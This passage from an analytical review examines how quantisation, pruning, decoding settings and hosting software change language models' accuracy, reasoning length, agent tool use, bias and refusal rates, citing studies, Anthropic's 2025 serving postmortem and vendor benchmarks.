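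Selection could also produce part of this difference. The questions that the original model got wrong include some on which it happened to write unusually long answers, and any other version of the model would tend to write less on those. Comparing the original with a second 16-bit run, using slightly different prompts or random sampling, would show how much of the difference is due to quantisation.

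Better calibration data reduced both the loss of accuracy and the extra reasoning length. With 3-bit GPTQ, switching from Wikipedia text to the model's own mathematical reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut its reasoning from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Quantisation-aware training achieved 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the original model. Asking the model to be brief was less reliable. At 4 bits, an instruction not to restate earlier steps cut token use on MBPP by 30% but lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%.

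### When cheaper tokens cost more

Extra tokens can cancel the time that quantisation saves. If a quantised model generates tokens S times as fast as the original and its inflation is I, its time per answer relative to the original is

(1 + I) / S

A quantised model that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast saves no time once its reasoning grows by 30%. On BBH, the general reasoning test, Qwen3-4B averaged 2,674 reasoning tokens at 16 bits and 3,417 with 4-bit GPTQ, an increase of 28%. Lian and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.4 for this kind of quantisation. With a speed-up of 1.2, the quantised model would take 6% longer per answer, and with 1.4 it would take 9% less time. When they timed the test, the 16-bit model took 285 seconds and a 4-bit version took 292. The quantised model still needs less memory, which may be reason enough to use it.

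The delay can be worse on a busy server, because each long answer takes up a place that another request could use. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B, making the reasoning 10% longer cut completed requests per second by about 15%. The slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for any visible reply, up from at least 1,050.

### Long inputs

Long prompts add to the KV cache, where a model stores attention data for every earlier token as it reads and writes. Engineers often round this data too. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions about passages hidden in long texts. As the text grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 73% to 60% with a 16-bit cache and from 43% to 16% with simple 4-bit rounding. A more elaborate method that used 4.89 bits per value scored 72% and 60%, so most of the simple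 method's shortfall came from its crude rounding.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) rounded the models themselves. At 8 bits, performance dropped by less than 3% in all cases except one, but the 4-bit format NF4 caused a statistically significant loss on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

### Agents and the errors they can afford

An agent works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and trying again, so it can recover from mistakes that would ruin a single answer. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested quantised agents on simulated customer-service conversations. The agent could make up to ten failed tool calls before the conversation ended.

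Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of its telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes that the 16-bit agent also made, but the 4-bit agent made them about two and a half times as often. The number of conversations that ended because of too many errors rose from 5 to 46 out of 456. When Jang and colleagues recalculated success from the logs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The score therefore depends heavily on how many failed calls are allowed, although an agent that really had only two chances might behave differently.

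Only two of ten combinations of model and task showed a significant increase in errors at 4 bits, and the second increase was small, from 0.3% of calls to 1.2%. The newer Qwen-3.6 models rarely called missing tools at either 16 or 4 bits. Rounding weights to 8 bits caused no significant loss in any combination.

After compression, a programming agent can reach a similar score while relying more on running its code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 345 attempts at competition problems, with a tool that let it run its programs before submitting them. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without using the tool and 10 with it. After 4-bit AWQ, it solved none without the tool and 25 with it. Total accuracy fell only from 7.8% to 7.2%. The shift also held on problems that both versions solved, so the quantised agent may have tested programs that the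 original would have submitted at once. If so, it lost little ability on those problems, but each solution took at least one more round of generating and running code.

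## Safety tests and bias in compressed models

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid stereotypes. A compressed model can keep its accuracy but lose some of this training. Studies disagree about how often that happens, largely because they test different models and score bias differently. One study found stereotypes in about a quarter of a quantised model's open-ended answers. It gives no figure for the uncompressed model on the same test, so it doesn't show that quantisation caused the stereotypes.

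### Stereotypes in a quarter of open-ended answers

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B with three compressed builds. One test used harmful requests that a model should refuse, and another used harmless requests that sound alarming. A third, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Ferrara used its ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown".

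The main test had 320 open-ended prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In one, a landlord wants a message for tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. Two other models judged whether each reply endorsed a stereotype. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5. The other was Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the model under test. All figures are percentages, and the open-ended results are for answers without prior reasoning:

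| Test | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| BBQ, correct | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| MMLU-Redux, correct | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Open-ended stereotypes, Claude as judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Open-ended stereotypes, Qwen as judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

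Refusals and BBQ scores barely changed, even in the 1.13-bit build. That build's high MMLU score is surprising, because Migdał found an ordinary 1.8-bit build of the similar Qwen3.8 27B unusable. Ferrara notes that the 1.13-bit build has a separate backbone, so it may differ from the others in more than rounding.

The two blanks are the main weakness, because Ferrara concludes that quantised models reach users "measurably more biased" without having run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model. If that model also gives stereotyped answers a quarter of the time, quantisation did not raise that rate.

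Results for 8-bit builds suggest that much of the bias predates compression. Ferrara also tested five smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B, at 8 bits and 2 bits. Claude found stereotypes in 20–30% of answers in every model family, with no clear change between the two precisions. An 8-bit build usually behaves much like its original, so the originals probably score in the same range. But with only 60 answers per build, a rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%, so the test could miss a sizeable change.

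*StereoTales*, from the AI testing company Giskard, also makes a low starting rate unlikely. Giskard had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages and found harmful associations in every model's output. It looked for statistical patterns across many stories, so the missing rate per answer can't be calculated from its results.

The best evidence that heavy compression adds bias comes from a second open-ended test, in which Qwen3.6-27B continued a biased text. With about 960 answers per build, Claude judged 13.5% of continuations biased at 5.24 bits and 23.0% at 2.79 bits. The difference is too large to be chance if the answers are independent. On the main test, the share of answers Claude judged biased barely changed for Qwen, but rose for Gemma-4-31B from 27.6% at 4.9 bits to 31.7% at 2.2 bits.

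The steady rise on the main test deserves little weight because Qwen3-8B was the judge. On a smaller set of 160 answers, its verdicts were uncorrelated with those of Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with each other 85% of the time. Ferrara also found that reasoning before answering roughly halves the rate in Qwen3.6-27B and has no effect in Gemma, but that finding is weakened too because it relies on the same Qwen judge.

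It isn't always clear what the judges counted as a stereotype. Ferrara lists 48 prompts that, according to Qwen, the 5.24-bit build answered neutrally all six times and the 1.13-bit build answered with a stereotype at least once. An independent judge then rated those answers for severity from 0 to 4. Ten scored 0, and none scored 4.

Some of the other examples are plainly bad. Asked to write biased dialogue about Jews for a novel, the 5.24-bit build refused, while the 1.13-bit build wrote that history shows them more inclined to accumulate wealth. Other examples are doubtful. A Spanish-speaking user asked for a paragraph praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador, and the more compressed build's response was listed as a stereotype for praising those colleagues' dedication, creativity and team spirit. The list also leaves out any prompts on which only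 the less compressed build gave a stereotype, so it can't show a net change.

### Models that stop answering "unknown"

In Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, the uncompressed models took the same test as the compressed ones. Each model answered 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. With three options, random guessing picks the stereotype 33.3% of the time. These are the results for Wanda, calibrated on C4 web text:

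| Model | Stereotyped answers, intact (%) | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 46.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 51.9 | 40.5 | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 | 27.6% |

Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves perplexity does the most harm to fairness. At 50% sparsity, only Mistral fits this description. Perplexity worsened more for Gemma and Phi than for Mistral, but neither gave more stereotyped answers than before pruning. For Phi, magnitude pruning at the same sparsity was much worse than Wanda, and its rate of stereotyped answers was about what guessing would produce.

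Mistral's 51.9% is well above 33.3%, but most of the increase could come from the pruned model choosing "unknown" less often rather than from active prejudice. A model that never chose "unknown" and picked one of the two groups at random would score 50%. On questions about age and social class, the pruned model did lean towards stereotypes, choosing them 61.7% and 58.5% of the time.

At 70% sparsity, the results look more like guessing. Gemma chose "unknown" 33.7% of the time and the stereotype 33.2%, about a third each. Rath and Maliakkal stress that 48–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at this level. They count a question as biased if the model picks the stereotype in any of its five attempts. That range lies between the 33% expected from a model that guessed once and repeated its answer and the 87% expected from one that guessed afresh each time.

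The same researchers put the same questions to quantised models in Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*. The table gives the percentage of previously unbiased questions on which a model began to choose the stereotype:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 41.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | – |

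In the two models that had both treatments, 4-bit storage did less harm than removing half the weights. The smallest figures may be partly due to chance, since the models chose their answers with some randomness and a second run of the original would also have changed a few. Compression also disrupted existing bias, as 3-bit models chose the stereotype less often on questions where the 16-bit models had always chosen it.

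### Bias scores that move in opposite directions

A bias score can improve because the model has become worse at predicting text. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of measure on the same models. One compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and an unbiased model should prefer each half the time. The other scores the answers a model writes. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantised to 3 bits with AWQ, its preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, closer to the unbiased 50%, but its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0.

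Marcuzzi and colleagues explain the contradiction by showing that quantisation lowered the probability the model assigned to both sentences. The model's MMLU accuracy also fell, from 63.1% to 42.6%.

Toxicity scores can mislead in the same way. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned and quantised four models of the Llama 2 generation. Magnitude pruning brought toxicity scores close to zero because the output was no longer language and the automatic classifier found nothing offensive in it. Under the other pruning methods, bias on multiple-choice tests stayed level or grew. Moderate quantisation mostly preserved accuracy, toxicity and bias, and later studies found much the same for 8-bit storage.

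Xu and colleagues also compared perplexity on African American English and standard English. Compression raised perplexity on both without closing the gap. Llama-2-13B with half its weights pruned still predicted standard English better than the intact model predicted African American English, so either version can work less well for speakers of African American English.

Opposite changes in bias can cancel out in a total, as they do with accuracy. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 50 quantised models with their originals on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the total. Where totals did change significantly, they were about as likely to improve as to worsen, which may explain why smaller studies reached conflicting conclusions. The share of responses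 that switched is uncertain for open-ended text, because on some datasets only 40–55% of the changes flagged by the automatic classifier were real.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across the quantised copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues also report extremes of −14.1% and +18.6%. The first comes from a 14-billion-parameter model and the second from one with 0.5 billion, although they describe both as occurring within the same model.

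### Refusals and fairness across methods

Ferrara's result for refusals does not hold for every model. von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original) on more than 40 datasets. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Their fairness score covers stereotypes, disparagement and preferences between groups. In the table, 100 means that the compressed model scored as well as its original:

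| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: reasoning | Safety | Fairness | Qwen2.5-7B: reasoning | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 40 | 101 | 85 | 79 | 77 | 58 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48 | 101 | 71 | 76 | 78 | 67 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87 | 98 | 68 | 95 | 93 | 103 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 81 | 84 | 77 | 99 | 87 | 72 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 88 | 102 | 70 | 97 | 96 | 67 |
| Distillation | 61 | 84 | 75 | 57 | 72 | 124 |

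(The distilled models are Minitron-Width for Llama and Low-Rank Clone for Qwen.)

Pruning with Wanda cut Llama's reasoning score by more than half but did not lower its safety score. Qwen, pruned the same way, kept most of its reasoning score but lost nearly a quarter of its safety score. Quantisation with GPTQ lowered the safety scores of both models. Qwen's reasoning score hardly changed under GPTQ, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have had no warning that safety had fallen.

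Across 17 combinations of compression method and model, retained performance had a rank correlation of −0.04 with safety, 0.33 with privacy and 0.36 with fairness. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't predict these qualities. That seems right for safety, but the sample is too small to tell for privacy and fairness, because a correlation across 17 combinations must reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with performance, at 0.73 to 0.90.

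Several differences could explain why compression weakened refusals in one study but not in the other. The model Ferrara tested is newer and more than three times as large, and its quantised files keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, which GPTQ does not. The refusal figures in *QuantiBias* also cover only direct requests, which a well-trained model refuses easily, while the *UNICOMP* score includes jailbreaks.

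Developers have little reason to choose the riskier methods for efficiency. AWQ cut Llama's file from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes in about 17 minutes. Wanda took 41 seconds but left the file the same size. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that producing the Minitron models took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster.

### Why calibration may overlook good conduct

Ferrara explains the steady refusals by their wide margins, much as Dutta and colleagues explained answer flips. Suppose the acceptable continuation has a lead of m in logits over the unacceptable one, and quantisation shifts that lead by random noise of scale σ. The chance that the model switches is

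Φ( −m / σ )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If m is 8 for a refusal and 1 for avoiding a stereotype, noise of scale 1 changes practically no refusals and 16% of the other answers. Doubling the noise changes 0.003% of refusals and 31% of the others. Ferrara suggests that refusals have wide margins because developers train for them directly, whereas few train a model not to volunteer stereotypes.

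The experiments didn't measure these margins, but Hua and colleagues provide indirect support. In their tests, quantisation changed 10–20% of the answers a model had been unsure of, compared with under 2% of its confident answers on most datasets.

Calibration could make the problem worse, because nobody chooses the calibration text to show whether the model avoids stereotypes. Ferrara derives a lower bound on the noise that reaches a given behaviour:

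σ² ≥ θ × ‖s‖² / C

Here s measures how strongly each weight affects the behaviour's margin, C measures how much the calibration text exercises those weights, and θ depends on the number of bits available. If C halves, the minimum variance doubles. The formula follows from its assumptions, but Ferrara did not measure C for bias and instead inferred that it is low from the same results the formula is supposed to explain.

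Rath and Maliakkal similarly argue that pruning with Wanda may remove the weights that help a model recognise an unanswerable question, because processing ordinary web text hardly uses them. They tried only one calibration set, and pruning with it did no such damage to Gemma or Phi at 50% sparsity.

Other evidence suggests that calibration matters more for pruning than for moderate quantisation. von Rad and colleagues raised a pruned Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 36.9% to 55% by calibrating with reasoning problems instead of web text, but the same change did not significantly improve quantised models. Hua and colleagues found that simple 4-bit rounding, which uses no calibration text, significantly changed 12% of bias measures, compared with 9% for GPTQ and 11% for AWQ, which do use it. If neglect during calibration were the main cause of the changes, simple rounding should have changed fewer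 measures than the other two.

*Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) takes bias into account during pruning by adding a term to SparseGPT's calculation, based on pairs of inputs that differ in the demographic group they mention. At 25% and 50% sparsity and under the 2:4 pattern, it added less bias than ordinary SparseGPT, and the pruned models' perplexity and accuracy held up. Under 2:4, adding longer and richer calibration texts improved fairness and task performance. The method targets bias, so its success doesn't show that adding harmful requests to the calibration data would protect refusals.

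### Whether every build needs its own test

Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the build that the evaluator ran, but developers often test at full precision and release a smaller version. Ferrara wants evaluators to state which precision and configuration they tested, and to include open-ended questions in several languages.

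Even without the disputed stereotype figures, there is still a case for stating which build was tested. GPTQ lowered both safety scores in *UNICOMP*, and Wanda nearly doubled Mistral's stereotyped answers, so a safety certificate for the original model would have been wrong about these compressed versions.

The article wrongly says that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The underlying paper found that most of the files contained 11–40% more bits than their names suggested, and that factor of 3 to 14 is the reduction from the original model's size.

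Ferrara says the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly depend on model evaluations. The article cites no provision in either law about quantised or otherwise modified versions, so it doesn't establish whether developers must retest a compressed version or whether current law leaves a gap.

The main objection to retesting everything is that it takes a lot of resources. Xu and colleagues made 35 compressed versions of each of their four models, so they had to run 144 models, including the originals, on every dataset. They left out larger models because they lacked the resources. Open-ended tests take even more work because someone has to judge the answers, and the judges disagree.

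There is also less reason to retest models at 8 bits. Hua and colleagues found that simple 8-bit rounding of the weights significantly changed only 2% of the bias measures they tracked, compared with 9–13% for 4-bit methods. Rath and Maliakkal found new bias on fewer than 1% of questions at 8 bits.

Quantising a model to 8 bits can still raise its bias scores. In tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, all three 8-bit methods raised Llama-3.1-8B's BBQ bias score, from 3.8 to between 5.3 and 5.9, while the other three models showed no significant change. Xu and colleagues found that one 8-bit method raised Llama-2-13B's bias score on questions about age by 9.4 points.

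The largest 8-bit loss occurred with SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights. Von Rad and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy fell from 79.2% to 56.8% in Llama and from 83.1% to 72.6% in Qwen. Both models did better with 4-bit AWQ, which rounds only the weights. Marcuzzi and colleagues also used SmoothQuant on Llama-3.1-8B and found only a small rise in bias. The first study's figures measure accuracy and the second's measure bias, and a model can get many more questions wrong without favouring the stereotype.

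It would therefore make sense to record the exact configuration of every build, and to run full retests only on models that are pruned, have weights below 8 bits or have rounded activations. Other models could get a short test focused on questions the original model answered with low confidence, since Hua and colleagues found those answers 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

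## When hosting changes the model

Most users of a large model send text to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines, and usually can't see which build produced the reply. The host may have quantised the weights. It also controls the software that formats the prompt, does the arithmetic and picks each token, so it can return worse answers without changing the weights. The largest losses described below came from that software. Common benchmarks are often too small to detect the smaller losses.

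### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the company's serving systems, which overlapped in time.

The first was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread work among servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more short prompts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic does not explain why these servers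 gave worse answers to short prompts.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in choosing the next token. Claude usually samples only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.045 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the program keeps the first three. To find them, it has to sort numbers spread across many chips. Anthropic used a fast approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens. Because of a compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely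 wrong results and could drop the most likely token. In the example, that would leave only the second and third tokens to choose from, although the model had given the first a probability of 80%.

An older workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished when they turned randomness off. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, the 16-bit format rounds a probability of 0.702 to about 0.703. If one step takes that rounded value as the maximum, and another keeps only tokens whose unrounded probability reaches it, even the most likely token is discarded.

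In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together) and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. The company could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

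### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests before releasing changes, and tried the changes on small groups of users first. It says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Averaging makes a fault like the first one hard to see. Suppose that the right servers answer 80% of questions correctly and the wrong ones 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points, and if 16% do, it falls by 1.6 points. A test of 1,000 questions could miss either drop, because chance alone can move a score of 80% by about 2.5 points either way. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. A user could therefore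 get the full 10-point loss for a whole conversation while most others noticed nothing.

Anthropic now uses an exact method to find the most likely tokens and does more of the surrounding arithmetic in 32 bits. It has added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where a routing fault would show up.

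This is a company's account of its own failure. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders can't verify the claim. The compiler fault is easier to check because Anthropic sent the engineers who developed the approximate method a small program that reproduces the fault.

### The same weights on different engines

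With open-weight models, researchers can keep the weights fixed and change only the software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models at 16 bits on five inference engines, the programs that run a trained model. They used the same prompts and type of processor, sent one request at a time, and set each engine to always pick the most likely token. They used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference.

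DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference library and 61.9% in Ollama, an inference engine popular with home users. Llama-3.1-8B's score also fell in Ollama, from 84.2% to 74.3%. Most other results on this test were much closer. Qwen3-30B's scores varied by 0.1 points across all the engines, and DeepSeek's scores in llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM were within 0.3 points of the reference.

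Pape and colleagues found two main causes. The first is the engines' default rules for adjusting logits before choosing a token, which users can correct once they know about them. For example, a penalty on words that have already appeared can change which token the engine chooses, even when the user has asked for the most likely one. The second is small numerical differences from optimisations in how each engine does its arithmetic.

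Agreement with the reference varied more than accuracy did. In Ollama, DeepSeek gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the GSM8K questions. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between engines, so a safety result may depend on the engine as well as on the weights. The gaps on GPQA Diamond are less reliable because the test has only 198 questions. The widest gap, 8.6 points, amounts to 17 answers, and a different engine might do better on another set of questions.

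### Decoding settings

A host or user can also change the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search develops several partial answers at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws a token at random, after a setting called the temperature, T, has adjusted the probabilities:

p(v) = exp( z(v) / T ) / Σ exp( z(u) / T )

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 1, sampling picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2.

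Ma and colleagues count decoding among the causes of model hemorrhage. They say that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, high temperatures can make text incoherent, and beam search reduces variety. In their experiment, changing the decoding method shifted Gemma-2-9B's score on GSM8K by less than two points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by about ten. On a test of 1,319 questions, chance could explain a two-point difference but not a ten-point one.

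DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was also the model that varied most between engines. It writes out long reasoning before it answers, which gives an unsuitable decoding setting more chances to cause errors. However, the user can restore the model's performance by changing the setting back, so it is doubtful whether a poor setting should count as model hemorrhage alongside deleted weights.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

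Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can also sell access to them. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about odd benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. A significant share came from users who had chosen the wrong decoding settings, and Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode on its own service. But it also found widespread differences between its service and those of other hosts.

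vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large such a difference can be and what can cause it. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used engine, and put it through Moonshot's test of tool use. The test sends 4,000 requests and counts how often the model calls a tool and whether each call has the required format:

| Set-up | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
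| Moonshot's "Turbo" service | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

(The article's text gives 971 valid calls after the repairs instead of 1,007.) The first attempt produced only about a sixth as many valid calls as Moonshot's service. The engineer found three causes, all in the software around the model:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. For security, it passed on only those options that Kimi's prompt-formatting function listed by name, and the option that adds this marker was not listed. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
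- Some earlier messages contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and Kimi's template then printed the code for that list in the middle of the prompt.
- vLLM's parser accepted only tool-call identifiers that began with "functions". If the conversation contained identifiers in another style, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM then discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

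After the repairs, the model still made more than 300 invalid calls, some of them to tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component that lets the model generate only tokens that fit a permitted tool. It also renames old identifiers before the model reads them. The service's perfect score therefore reflects both the model and this extra software. A host that runs the same weights without this software can score well below that, even if it has not quantised them.

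Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across vendors and promotes Moonshot's own service as better at tool calls. Moonshot gains if customers distrust other hosts, but it has published the test, so a host that disputes a result can rerun it.

Moonshot's own two services differed by 15 tool calls out of 4,000 requests, so a gap of that size between hosts is not evidence of a real difference. For long answers, Moonshot's newer set of checks uses the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 32 attempts at each. In a single attempt at the whole set, one wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points. With 960 answers and an official score of 98.4%, random variation in sampling moves the average by less than a point. This precision takes a lot of computing, since the full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with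 eight graphics processors each.

### Cloudflare's 4-bit GLM-5.2

Some hosts quantise the weights and publish tests to show that customers lose nothing. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company serves GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Cloudflare converted the weights from 8-bit floating point to 4-bit integers, which cut their size from 705 to 421 gigabytes and made text generation 16–55% faster. The company still uses the 8-bit weights to process prompts, because unpacking the 4-bit ones slows that stage.

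Cloudflare also rounds the KV cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, from 16 to 8 bits for another model, Kimi K2.6. A server can then hold twice as much text in memory and handle 64 requests at once, where it previously ran out of memory after 32. Cloudflare puts the saving at roughly 30% per token. These are its accuracy figures for both changes, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2, 8-bit weights | GLM-5.2, 4-bit weights | Kimi K2.6, 16-bit cache | Kimi K2.6, 8-bit cache |
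|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.39 | 93.56 | 94.24 | 94.09 |
| MMLU | 86.60 | 86.54 | 89.11 | 89.04 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.80 | 80.47 | 80.29 | 79.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.93 | 64.85 | 66.72 | 67.49 |

Cloudflare concludes that the 4-bit weights cause no loss of accuracy and that the two cache formats are indistinguishable, but its figures support a weaker claim. If the company used all 1,319 GSM8K questions, the 4-bit version got about 85 wrong and the 8-bit version about 74. Assuming the two runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.0. The 4-bit weights could therefore have no effect on accuracy, or they could increase errors by nearly half.

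The one-point drop on MMLU-Pro with the 8-bit cache is harder to dismiss. That test has about 12,000 questions, so one point is about the largest difference that chance would be likely to produce between two independent runs. Since both versions answered the same questions, a count of the answers that changed would probably show more clearly whether the drop was due to chance, but Cloudflare doesn't publish one. A single borderline result among several tests is still weak evidence of harm.

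The choice of tests matters more than their size. None of the four tests requires long reasoning, programming or work over many turns, where compressed models tend to lose most. Cloudflare's internal benchmark has only 63 tasks, and each version passed the same number as its counterpart. The results do fit Quesma's finding that a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, lost little at 4 bits.

Umans AI's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, by contrast, concludes that a build of GLM-5.2 in a different 4-bit format is not worth serving. It argues that rounding a finished model is often fine for short interactions, but Umans AI prefers models whose developers trained them to tolerate the rounding.

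collectgarbage, in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, compared Z.ai's own 8-bit service with two hosts that sold quantised versions. The quantised versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers ran on until they reached the token limit, at the customer's expense. One host that charged less per token cost 11% more in practice, and one with the same listed price cost 40% more. A 6% increase in tokens can't account for a 40% premium by itself, so other differences between the hosts must have contributed.

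The same comparison included DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer had trained for 4-bit weights. That model's results varied much less between hosts. Hosts can serve it cheaply in the format it was trained for, so they have less reason to alter it.

### When a cache changes the answer

An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. Most engines store the attention data for text they have already processed so that they don't have to compute it again, which is called prefix caching. Caching shouldn't affect the answer, but it can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different result. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

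Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured how often this changes what an agent does. Each model worked through 80 simulated tasks that required several rounds of tool calls, always choosing the most likely token, and the server handled one request at a time. With caching off, a second run reproduced every token and every reported probability of the first, in all ten combinations of model, engine and precision.

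Many tasks ran differently with caching on. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp. The second and third columns give the percentage of tasks in which the cached run differed from the uncached one. The last column gives the median change caching made to the gap between the two highest logits.

| Precision | First test | Average over ten task orders | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
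| 16 bits | 36.2 | 37.4 | 0.028 |
| 8 bits | 61.3 | 59.5 | 0.10 |
| 4 bits | 75.0 | 82.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 bits | 77.5 | 77.1 | 0.14 |

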